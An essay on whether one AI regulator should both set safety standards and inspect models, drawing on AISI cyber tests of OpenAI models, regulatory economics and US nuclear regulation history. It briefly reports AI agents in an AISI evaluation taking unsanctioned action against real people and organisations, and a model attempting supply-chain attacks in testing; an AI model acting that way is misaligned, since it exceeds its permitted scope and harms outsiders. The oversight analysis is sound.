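# Should AI Standard-Setting and AI Inspection Live in the Same Institution?

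## What standard-setting and inspection are

Standard-setting means deciding what a firm or product must achieve, in forms that range from binding law to technical specifications. Inspection means checking a particular firm or product against a standard, through documents, tests or visits. Almost every regulated industry has both. Some governments give both jobs to one institution, others divide them among two or more, and quite a few have switched from one arrangement to the other, often after a serious failure. A government that sets up an overseer for artificial intelligence (AI) must also decide whether the people who define "safe enough" will test the models.

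### The functions

Suppose a government wants to limit how much help an AI model may give with cyberattacks. Developers already set roughly this kind of limit for themselves. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, describes a level of hacking ability called Critical. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws that nobody has yet fixed) of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Reaching Critical triggers stronger safeguards, not a ban. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, was at that level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls.

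Setting the standard comes first. For the cyber limit, this means choosing which attackers matter (amateurs, or gangs that already have skilled staff), how much help is too much, and whether the limit covers models that a developer uses only internally. These are value judgments more than technical questions. A model that is good at finding security flaws also helps the people who fix them, so any limit gives up some usefulness for protection, and someone has to decide how much.

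Test designers turn the words of a standard into a procedure. They build the network that the model will attack, decide how long the model may work and how many attempts it gets, and set the score that counts as a breach.

Inspecting means running that procedure on a particular model and comparing the result with the limit. Evaluation is a wider term for any testing of what an AI model can or will do. An evaluation counts as inspection only when someone compares the result with a standard, and much AI testing has no official standard.

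If the model fails, an enforcer can order the developer to repair its safeguards, restrict the release or impose a fine. These actions require legal power, and an inspector without it can only report what it finds.

Accident investigators try to work out why an attack happened, and they may find that the limit was too loose or that the inspectors missed something. That finding is awkward to report if the investigators work for the body that set the limit or ran the tests. Testers can also have accidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and has no regulatory powers, found in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published the incident report itself, and later its own account of the causes.

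Promotion is an official duty to help an industry grow. An official with that duty has a reason to want the model on sale on time, whatever the cyber test shows.

Promotion matters here because people who call for "separation" in regulation can mean three things: separating rule-writing from inspection, separating regulation from promotion, or separating the regulator from the firms to prevent capture, where the regulator comes to serve the firms' interests. A country can have any one of these without the others. For example, a ministry that exists to attract AI companies could house rule-writing and testing offices that have no contact with each other, and a single body that both writes rules and tests AI systems could have no duty to promote the industry.

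### Five arrangements

Leaving promotion aside, there are five common ways to distribute the writing of the cyber limit and the testing of models against it.

1. A combined body. One institution writes the limit and tests the models. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is a combined body and also a private one. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. In the Cato Institute's account, FINRA and its predecessors relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms, investigate violations and expel members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised.
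2. A combined body with internal separation. One institution does both jobs, but the rule-writers and the inspectors are different staff or answer to different managers. The two lines meet somewhere, usually at a director or a board, and whoever sits there settles the quarrels.
3. Separate public bodies. One agency writes the limit and another tests. If the testers find the limit unworkable they cannot amend it. They have to persuade the other agency.
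4. Public rules with private inspectors. The government writes the limit, and private firms or non-profits test. Connecticut is trying this, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report. Under a law of May 2026 the state can select up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers, and have them check AI systems against risk standards that the state sets.
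5. Private rules with public inspectors. The industry writes the limit and officials do the testing. AISI's work on Astra comes close to this. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, and government staff tested OpenAI's models for the sort of ability that the definition describes.

Real institutions don't fit the list neatly. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* itself, but did so to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework is therefore a private rule written to satisfy public law, and its inspector could be public or private. FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC reviews them.

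### What inspecting an AI developer involves

Much of inspection is document review. Developers write risk reports, test results and internal reviews, and an inspector asks for the unpublished versions and then asks questions about them. For example, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. The review drew on a copy containing five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Document review is cheap, and it is the only way to learn how a company reached a decision, but the inspector mostly sees the company's own account of itself.

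Testing the model gets around some of that. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberate way in, put its design through a security review, and had three OpenAI models try to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Tests like this depend on the developer's cooperation, because AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

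A test of the finished model also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around the model as on the model itself. To check those, an inspector needs to work inside the company. OpenAI has begun to allow this on a trial basis. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months to look at training, evaluations and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, another evaluator, has agreed to spend six weeks there judging how good OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

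In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues give the fullest list of what an inspector might need. It includes the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They also grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

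For now, the companies largely set the terms of access. OpenAI describes its testing agreements with AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that such access typically comes one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Even inspectors with good access may not be able to publish what they saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, which is useful, but readers still cannot check the reasoning.

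### When the test settles the rule

In many older industries, the choice of measuring instrument doesn't change the rule. A speed limit of 50 means the same thing whichever radar gun the police buy. The cyber limit has no such instrument, so whoever picks the test often decides what the limit means.

Take the amount of computing that a model may use in a test. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards on any model that can carry out an attack that would take a skilled human eight hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the leading models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and a rough measure of computing spent) and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The same models would fall well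 under the eight-hour limit on the smaller budget and well over it on the larger one, so whoever chooses the budget decides whether the safeguards apply.

Setting the budget at what a real attacker would spend still requires deciding whose attacks the limit is meant to stop, since a state intelligence service can spend far more than a lone criminal. That decision belongs to the standard-setter. AISI also notes that as tokens get cheaper, abilities that were once too expensive to use come within reach, so a budget that is realistic this year will soon be too small.

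The choice of target matters just as much. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model got a perfect score on a public benchmark called ExploitBench. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 39% of the challenges graded Hard and none of those graded Elite. On AISI's network, it got through in every run that finished. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. But if a regulator wrote that a model "must not be able to mount a serious attack" and left the rest to the inspectors, GPT-6 Astra would fail if they used ExploitBench or AISI's network, and pass if they took "serious" to mean Irregular's Elite grade.

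AISI also turned off the model's safeguards, and noted that its results do not describe what the public can get from the model. Testing without safeguards measures what the model could do for someone who stole it or broke its protections, while testing with them measures what a paying customer can get out of it. A government might reasonably want to limit either, but these are different rules, and if the rule-writers don't specify which they mean, the tester chooses for them. Anthropic makes the general point in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), explaining that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

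Car exhaust limits work in a similar way. Governments set them in grams per kilometre over a prescribed driving cycle, and the cycle is as much a part of the rule as the number. But a driving cycle can stay in the regulations for years, while AI tests quickly become outdated. Nguyen and colleagues observe that models reach the top scores on benchmarks, that published results often leave out their uncertainty, and that there is no settled science of assessing the most advanced models. So somebody has to keep rebuilding the test, and each new version may change what it takes to meet the limit.

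Proposals differ on who should define the tests. Nguyen and colleagues want a single body to define both "tested" and "safe", and that body would take no industry money and run no evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria. Their main worry is that a company will choose its own test, so the two proposals are less opposed than they sound, though they still give the decision to different bodies. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which systems need a check and on what criteria. Private verifiers would apply those criteria but not decide which risks deserve regulation, though they would still have to choose a token budget.

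A test can also become a rule without anyone deciding that it should. AISI cannot order a developer to do anything, but if ministers, customers and insurers start to ask how a model did on AISI's network, developers will prepare for that network, and its difficulty will become a de facto rule. OpenAI seems to welcome some movement in this direction. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's testing work with CAISI and AISI as a foundation for practices that can later be standardised.

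For AI, then, asking who wrote the rules has to include asking who designed the test, which is worth asking in older industries too. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors, audit watchdogs, food inspectorates and police inspectorates have little in common, but the same questions apply to all of them: who wrote the rules, who inspected, what went wrong, what the government changed, and what happened next. The last is usually the hardest to answer, because governments that merge or split a regulator after a scandal tend to change its budget, powers and leadership at the same time, and any improvement that follows may owe very little to the reorganisation.

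## The arguments for one institution and for two

Most of the arguments about combining rule-setting with inspection apply equally to reactors, banks and AI models. The example here is the cyber limit from the previous section.

### The case for combining

Inspectors learn things about a rule that its writers could not have known when they wrote it. Suppose a tester notices that a model was still making progress when its computing budget ran out. The model passes, but the tester suspects that the budget is too small and the limit looser than intended. In a combined body, the tester can take the logs to whoever set the budget and argue the point at length. In a split system, the tester writes a report, and people at the other institution, who never saw the test, interpret it. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont 2000), a review of the economics of having several regulators, lists lost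 coordination among the disadvantages of dividing regulation among them.

Two institutions can share logs and lend each other staff. Putting both functions in one institution doesn't ensure that people act on inspectors' findings, since a manager may find it easier to dismiss a junior colleague than a published report. The two arrangements should therefore be compared by how often a finding leads to a change, which the worked example below quantifies.

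Expertise is also scarce. Laffont advised developing countries with few trained regulators to start with centralised regulation and simple rules, and to divide the work later as expertise grew. He was writing about electricity and telecommunications, but AI has a similar shortage. Few people can run a serious test of a leading AI model, and the AI companies want to hire them too. This is a stronger reason to pool testers than to combine them with rule-writers, because a rule-writing body needs only enough technical staff to understand test reports and question how the tests were designed. That takes far fewer people than running the tests.

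A combined body can also give firms a single interpretation of a rule. In *Socially Responsible Agencies*, Tirole (2023) considers central banks, competition authorities and courts all taking on climate policy, and complains, among other things, that firms have to guess how each will judge the same conduct. A firm faces a similar problem if the rule-writer and the inspector interpret a rule differently. But a single interpretation can be a bad one, and a firm that objects to it has to take that up with the people who wrote the rule. When two competent bodies disagree about what a rule means, their disagreement is a sign that the wording probably needs work.

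Another argument for a single institution is that it makes clear who is responsible. If an AI model that passed its test helps to shut down a hospital, ministers know whom to summon. When many agencies are in charge of one policy, Tirole warns, "All being accountable may mean that no-one is." But he also notes that the head of an agency with several jobs can excuse failure at one by pointing to another. A body that will carry all the blame also has the most to lose by admitting that its rule was wrong.

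### The case for separating

An official who concedes that the cyber limit is too loose also concedes that every model approved under it might be unsafe. It is more comfortable to conclude that the firm broke the rule or that the accident was a fluke, and an official can do so without being dishonest. Laffont describes a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which officials are rewarded only through the decisions that follow from their evidence. An official who has found good evidence for one option gains nothing by looking for evidence against it, because the two findings would cancel out and lead to no decision. Two officials who each look for one kind of evidence therefore search harder than one who looks for both. By this reasoning, a separate inspector whose job is to find faults in the rule will find more of them than the rule's author will.

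Tirole adds that rival advocates need a referee, such as a prime minister who settles a dispute between the economy ministry and a spending ministry. Without one, a disagreement between inspector and rule-writer leaves the rule unchanged. Separate rule-writers also take pride in their rules, and may defend them more stubbornly against outsiders than against colleagues.

Separating the two bodies protects against capture only if an honest body can expose a captured one. The argument for separation is that a firm would have to win over two sets of officials instead of one, but winning over either can be enough. If the firm persuades the rule-writer to set the cyber limit so high that no model reaches it, every model will pass even an honest inspection. If it persuades the inspector to run a weak test, its model will pass however strict the limit is. The firm can therefore target whichever body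 is easier to persuade. To counter this, an honest inspector could publish a finding that the limit is meaningless, or an honest rule-writer could ask why no model ever fails the test.

The oldest objection to combining the two functions is that it concentrates power. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that all would be lost if the same man or the same body made the laws, carried out public decisions and judged crimes and disputes. A combined regulator that can also impose fines comes fairly close to this, since it writes the rule, interprets it, accuses a firm of breaking it and sets the penalty. In the United States, the objection becomes a constitutional one when the regulator is private. But Montesquieu worried most about combining judging with the other powers. An independent tribunal, or a right of appeal to the courts, would answer much of the objection while leaving rule-writing and inspection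 together.

### What the economic models separate

Economists have modelled several ways of dividing a regulator, and people often cite the results to support separation in general. But the division modelled is usually not the one between standard-setting and inspection.

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort 1999) deals with capture. Laffont's review includes a simplified version of the argument. A government pays a monopoly to supply a public service. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one, collect the higher payment and keep the difference, which economists call its information rent. The government hires regulators to find out the firm's costs. A regulator either obtains proof that costs are low or finds nothing, and can hide any proof in return for a bribe. The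 firm will pay up to its whole rent for silence, so the government has to offer regulators a reward for proof that is at least as good as the bribe.

In an example with invented numbers, the rent is 100 and there are two independent ways of investigating the firm, each with an even chance of producing proof if costs are low. A single regulator who uses both methods will then have proof three times in four and needs a reward of 100 each time to turn down a bribe, so the rewards average 75. If each method goes to a different regulator, a regulator with proof knows that the other has an even chance of having it too. If the other reports, the firm has nothing left to protect and will pay no bribe, so the expected bribe is only 50 and a reward of 50 is enough. Each regulator collects it half the time, so the two together cost 50 on average instead of 75.

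The saving depends on the regulators not cooperating with each other, which Laffont calls the major weakness of this kind of argument. If each knew what the other had found, they could coordinate their demands, and keeping two regulators honest would cost as much as keeping one honest. Bodies that supervise each other are especially well placed to trade favours. Laffont and Martimort also consider only bribery deals that the firm would accept whatever its hidden costs. If the officials are already honest, dividing the methods between them gains nothing. Shleifer and Vishny found in 1993 that several officials who each demand their own bribe produce more bribery than one would, but Laffont replies that they left out the rewards a government can offer for honesty.

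In the model, both regulators are inspectors. Either one can expose the firm with proof, so the firm has to keep both quiet. If one regulator wrote the rules and the other inspected, the firm could get what it wants by capturing either. The model therefore supports having two independent inspectors. AISI and CAISI testing the same OpenAI model are closer to that arrangement than a rule-writing ministry and a testing institute would be.

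Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) apply the idea to safety in *The Public Management of Risk*. A firm can take care, which makes an accident less likely, or save the money. One official may inspect before any accident, and an official may also investigate after one. The model assumes that large bribes are disproportionately hard to move and hide. If one body does both jobs, the firm can offer it a steady, moderate bribe that is payable whatever happens later. A separate investigator would uncover the payments, so the firm can safely pay the inspector only when no investigation succeeds. It then has to pay larger bribes in fewer cases, and loses more of the money in moving and hiding them. This makes bribery less worthwhile, so the government can keep the inspector honest more cheaply. The advantage of separation disappears if large bribes are no harder to hide than small ones, or if officials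 are honest. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet also expect separation to bring more investigations and larger budgets.

Canada's Department of Transport used to set air safety standards, run airports, license airlines, enforce its rules and investigate crashes. Growing concern about independence led the government to create the Canadian Aviation Safety Board to take over the investigations, but rule-writing and inspection stayed together.

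In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1998; journal version 1999), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole leave bribery aside and ask why officials on fixed pay work hard. Tirole set out the reasoning in an earlier lecture, *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993). Nobody knows exactly how talented an official is. Results depend on talent, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the results. An official who slacks gets worse results, which superiors, voters and future employers attribute to a lack of talent. So officials work hard for the sake of their reputations.

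A second task weakens this incentive. Suppose talent and luck vary by the same amount, and the official's talent shows equally in both tasks. If outsiders see one result, an extra point on it raises their estimate of the official's talent by half a point. If they see two results, an extra point on either raises the estimate by only a third of a point, because each is now one of two pieces of evidence. An hour of work on either task therefore adds less to the official's reputation, so the official does less in total. Tirole later summed this up as "grasp all, lose all". The incentive is weaker still when outsiders don't know which task the official was trying to do, because they then hesitate to give full credit for a success. Dewatripont and colleagues conclude that specialised officials have stronger incentives.

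All this depends on outsiders being able to see the results, which is difficult when a safety regulator's best results are accidents that didn't happen. Garicano and Lastra (2009), writing about financial supervisors after the banking crisis, argue that supervisory work is so hard to measure that the new supervisors of system-wide risk should have less independence than usual. They also use organisational economics to recommend merging supervisors within each country, so that field doesn't consistently favour separate institutions.

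The career model best fits the separation of regulation from promotion, where success at one job can mean failure at the other. Tirole's example is an electricity company that has to sell more power and also advise its customers on using less. Writing rules and inspecting firms are different, because outsiders can judge both by whether accidents become rarer. But inspections are easy to count and few people notice a good rule revision, so ambitious staff in a combined body may do many inspections and let the rules go out of date. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) treats the grouping of tasks into jobs as a way of controlling incentives. A director can therefore address the problem without a second institution by assigning rule revision and inspection to different jobs.

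### A worked example

Suppose inspections have begun to show that a safety rule is inadequate, and consider some invented probabilities. In a combined body, officials admit the fault and fix the rule with probability 0.6. In a split system, the inspector has no rule to defend and reports the fault with probability 0.9, but the rule-writer acts on the report with probability only 0.5, so the chance that the rule gets fixed is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The combined body is more likely to fix the rule, even though its officials are much less frank than the separate inspector.

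Two institutions do better than one only if the rule-writer acts on more than two thirds of the inspector's reports (0.6 ÷ 0.9). Even if the inspector reported every fault, the chance of a fix would rise only to 0.5, still below the single institution's 0.6. If the rule-writer acted on seven reports in ten instead of five, the chance would rise to 0.63. A government with a split system like this would do better to set the rule-writer a deadline for answering reports than to spend more on inspection.

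The two systems also differ in what happens to unfixed faults. In the combined body, 40% of faults go unfixed and are not disclosed outside it. In the split system, 10% go unreported and another 45% are on record but unfixed. Recording those faults has some value if legislators, insurers or journalists can read the reports and put pressure on the rule-writer, but very little if the reports are confidential, as much AI testing is.

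The example assumes that every reported fault is real. Inspectors make mistakes, and a separate rule-writer can catch some of them. Laffont discusses a model of this trade-off by Sah and Stiglitz. Suppose an official wrongly rejects one good proposal in ten and wrongly accepts one bad proposal in ten. Alone, the official approves 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones. If two such officials, erring independently, must both agree, they approve 81% of the good changes and only 1% of the bad ones. Requiring a second approval is worthwhile when bad changes are common and do great damage, but not when most proposed changes are sound. Most proposals to update AI tests are probably sound, because new models outgrow the tests within months.

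### What each side predicts

Speed of correction is the easiest thing to check because files are dated. If the probabilities in the example were annual and constant, the combined body would take about 20 months on average to fix a bad rule, and the split system about 27. If the supporters of combining are right, combined bodies should take less time to change a rule after an inspector first notes a problem. Supporters of separation would expect an important exception for faults that embarrass a combined body's own rule-writers, which it would be slow to fix and might leave until there is an accident.

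Candour about faulty rules is harder to observe. If separation works as its supporters think, separate inspectorates will publish criticism of the rules before anything goes wrong, while faults in a combined body's rules will come out through crashes, courts, journalists and public inquiries. But a lack of published criticism from a combined body proves little, because its staff may have fixed the rule quietly. The evidence that would count against a combined body is a pattern of cases where its inspectors knew of a fault, the rule stayed the same, and nobody outside heard about it until people got hurt.

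After a failure in a split system, supporters of a combined institution would expect each body to blame the other. The inspectors will say they applied the rule as written, and the rule-writers will say nobody told them it was failing. Officials in a combined institution have no other body to blame and will tend to blame the firm, because a breach by the firm is the only explanation that faults neither the rule nor the inspection. Inquiries usually take evidence from everyone involved, so their reports should show whom officials blamed.

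De facto rules should be more common where the inspector cannot amend the formal ones. An inspector who thinks the cyber limit is too loose can't lower it, but can get much the same effect by building a harder test, and will be more tempted to do so if the rule-writer is slow. A combined body can change the rule itself, but formal amendments take time there too. Its staff may prefer to issue guidance, and no outside body would be well placed to notice how far that guidance had drifted from the rule. If de facto rules are just as common in combined bodies, the more likely cause is that formal rules are vague and slow to change, which splitting or merging the regulator would do little to fix.

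## Nuclear power in the United States

For twenty years, one federal agency wrote the safety rules for American nuclear power plants, licensed and inspected the plants, and had a legal duty to help the industry grow. In 1974 Congress gave the duty to promote the industry to another agency and left rules, licensing and inspection together. The history therefore provides evidence on how a duty to promote an industry affects its regulator, and on how an agency that both writes the rules and inspects against them performs without that duty.

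### The double duty

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build power reactors for the first time. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which until then had mainly made nuclear weapons, to encourage those companies and to protect the public from radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these jobs proved incompatible within a single agency. Both men worked as historians for the AEC's successor.

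AEC officials cared about safety, since an accident could ruin the industry they were trying to build. But they could assume that later research would settle a safety question, whereas a utility that lost interest would not build at all. Congress also pushed the AEC toward development. As Walker explains in *Containing the Atom* (1992), all atomic legislation went through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was also the AEC's only overseer. Many of its members wanted reactors built faster, and in 1956 two of them nearly won passage of a bill requiring the AEC to build six reactors itself.

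That year a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's regulatory staff were more hopeful, and the commissioners approved a construction permit by three votes to one. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Commissioner Harold Vance, who worried that waiting might delay an important programme. The chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress he would be at the groundbreaking. When the governor of Michigan asked for the advisory committee's report, the AEC refused. The utilities built the reactor, and in 1966 part of its core melted after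 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant.

The Joint Committee asked its staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against separating the two roles for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead opened licensing to more public scrutiny. In 1957 it gave the advisory committee a legal basis, made the committee's licensing reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because they were attached to an insurance bill that the industry badly wanted.

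In 1961 the AEC tried to separate regulation from development internally. The regulatory staff had reported to the general manager, who also ran reactor development. They now reported to a director of regulation, who answered directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners still oversaw both, and development took up far more of their time. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that eventually broke up the AEC, shows that regulation had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff and one laboratory worth $1.7 million, out of technical facilities worth $9.7 billion. The 1961 change also left safety research with the development staff, so the regulators depended on them for experiments.

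### The emergency cooling dispute

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. Until the mid-1960s, the AEC relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if that system failed. Then utilities began ordering much bigger reactors. At the advisory committee's urging, the AEC set up a task force, which reported in 1967 that a melted core could break through the containment. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling, and there was very little experimental evidence that it worked.

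The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose since the early 1960s. The project ran years late, partly because the AEC moved money from it to the breeder programme, over the protests of the regulatory staff and the advisory committee. Articles in *Science* later alleged that the development division had also forbidden its safety researchers to deal directly with the regulators.

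In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of that water escaped through the same break as the original coolant. The tests showed that the calculations behind the safety case had missed something, but the model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to show that real systems would fail.

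The problem came at an awkward time for the AEC, when utilities wanted faster licences and the chairman was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor. While a task force studied the problem, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the commissioners issued "interim acceptance criteria", which took effect immediately. The criteria in effect limited the heat a reactor could produce, so some plants would have to run at lower power.

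The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories expressed similar doubts in milder language. The AEC agreed to hold public hearings, hoping to settle the matter once instead of in every licensing case. The hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Ford and Kendall (1974), who took the critics' side, point out that the AEC staffed the hearing board with its own employees. Its regulatory staff also gave evidence as one of the parties, along with the four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. Even so, the hearings made public how far the AEC's own experts disagreed about the criteria.

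Critics also sued in 1973 to stop plants that the AEC had licensed under the interim criteria. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), they alleged that the AEC had ignored both its advisory committee and the heads of its own cooling research programme. The court dismissed the case, mainly for lack of jurisdiction, so the allegation never went to trial. The AEC issued the final rule in December 1973, with small but important changes to the interim criteria. One lowered the highest temperature that the metal tubes around the fuel could reach in an accident, from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

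The AEC's double duty harmed the rule less than it harmed people's ability to find out about it. The regulatory staff took the tests seriously and acted within months. But the AEC had badly underfunded the research that would have exposed the problem earlier, it hid the results when they came, and its dissenting experts got a public hearing only because outsiders forced one. The final changes were small, perhaps because the staff had got the rule nearly right the first time, or perhaps because a board of AEC employees was never likely to change it much.

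### What Congress split and what it kept together

By 1973 nuclear critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Nixon's administration wanted to split the agency for a different reason. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and, presumably, license them faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons work, the laboratories and the development of nuclear power, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became responsible for safety. A budget office memo in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) put the NRC at about 1,900 employees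 and $140 million, against 7,124 employees and $4.2 billion for the development agency.

The Act kept standard-setting, licensing, inspection and enforcement in one institution. The Senate committee's complaint was about promotion, and it did not propose a separate inspectorate. Under the AEC, a single director had supervised separate directorates for regulations, licensing and inspection. The committee abolished that post and organised the new agency by subject, with one office each for reactor safety, the security of nuclear materials, and research. All three heads reported directly to the commissioners, so that no superior with other priorities could keep their views from the commissioners.

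The research office was a response to the cooling dispute. Under the administration's original bill, the NRC would have had to use the development agency's researchers or outside contractors. The committee thought separation would be incomplete if the NRC could only evaluate experiments chosen by the agency promoting nuclear power. It expected most of the AEC's 54 safety research managers to move to the NRC, and wanted them to have full access to the development agency's laboratories. The NRC would still use that agency's equipment, but its own staff would decide what to test.

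### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and coolant poured out of the reactor. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators didn't realise that they were losing coolant and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted as a result. The containment held and very little radioactivity escaped. Regulators had spent years on the danger of a large pipe breaking and paid far less attention to small leaks and confused operators.

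The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, found that the NRC had a warning before the accident. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also interrupted the emergency cooling during an incident. The NRC's published description listed the event as a valve malfunction and did not mention what the operators had done. In 1978 an NRC inspector saw the danger and raised it within the inspection office, but nothing happened for about five months. A week before the accident, he went directly to two NRC commissioners, who thought the issue deserved a closer look.

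This kind of case is the strongest evidence against a combined body. The inspector worked for the same agency as the people who could have changed the rules, yet the agency did not act on his finding. The Kemeny Commission blamed poor communication inside the NRC, whose main offices worked independently and exchanged little information. Poor communication is one of the main drawbacks of a split system, and the NRC had it without the benefit of a separate inspectorate that could have published the warning.

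The rules also determined what inspectors looked at. The NRC labelled some equipment "safety-related" and ordinarily did not inspect the rest. The relief valve that stuck open did not have this label because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and the second valve did not have it because the relief valve was in front of it. The inspections that did take place were not thorough either. Shortly before the accident, the principal inspector for the damaged reactor completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

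After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's inspection office concluded that the operators would have prevented it if they had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. The Kemeny Commission replied that the operators had not known for more than two hours that they were losing coolant, and that the procedures were inconsistent and misleading anyway. The inspection office belonged to the agency responsible for the rules, and it blamed the firm, as supporters of separating the two functions would expect.

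The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it kept the AEC's habit of doing so. Nearly all its people had come from the AEC, and one commissioner said that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. The Commission's main structural proposal was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five commissioners but strengthened the chairman's powers.

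The NRC tried to make better use of having both functions in one institution. It stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant and set up an office to look for patterns in operating reports from all of them, which no one had done systematically before. Safety and reliability improved significantly in the following years. Walker and Wellock attribute this to the industry's own changes in operator training, management, control rooms and equipment. The NRC had tightened its operator training requirements after the accident, so it may deserve some of the credit, but it's hard to know how much.

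### Davis-Besse in 2002

In August 2001 the NRC told owners of one common type of reactor to check by December 31 for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant, asked to wait until a planned shutdown at the end of March. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor by the deadline but then shelved it. The NRC let the plant run until February 16, 2002. When workers inspected the lid, they found that corrosion had eaten a hole in it about the size of a football, removing some 70 pounds of steel. Only a lining three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the coolant at that spot. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called the incident the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island.

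The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reported on December 30, 2002. ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* says the Inspector General found that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The Inspector General connected this to an NRC performance goal of reducing unnecessary regulatory burden on licensees. The NRC no longer had a duty to help the industry grow, but its staff still had an official reason to consider the industry's costs.

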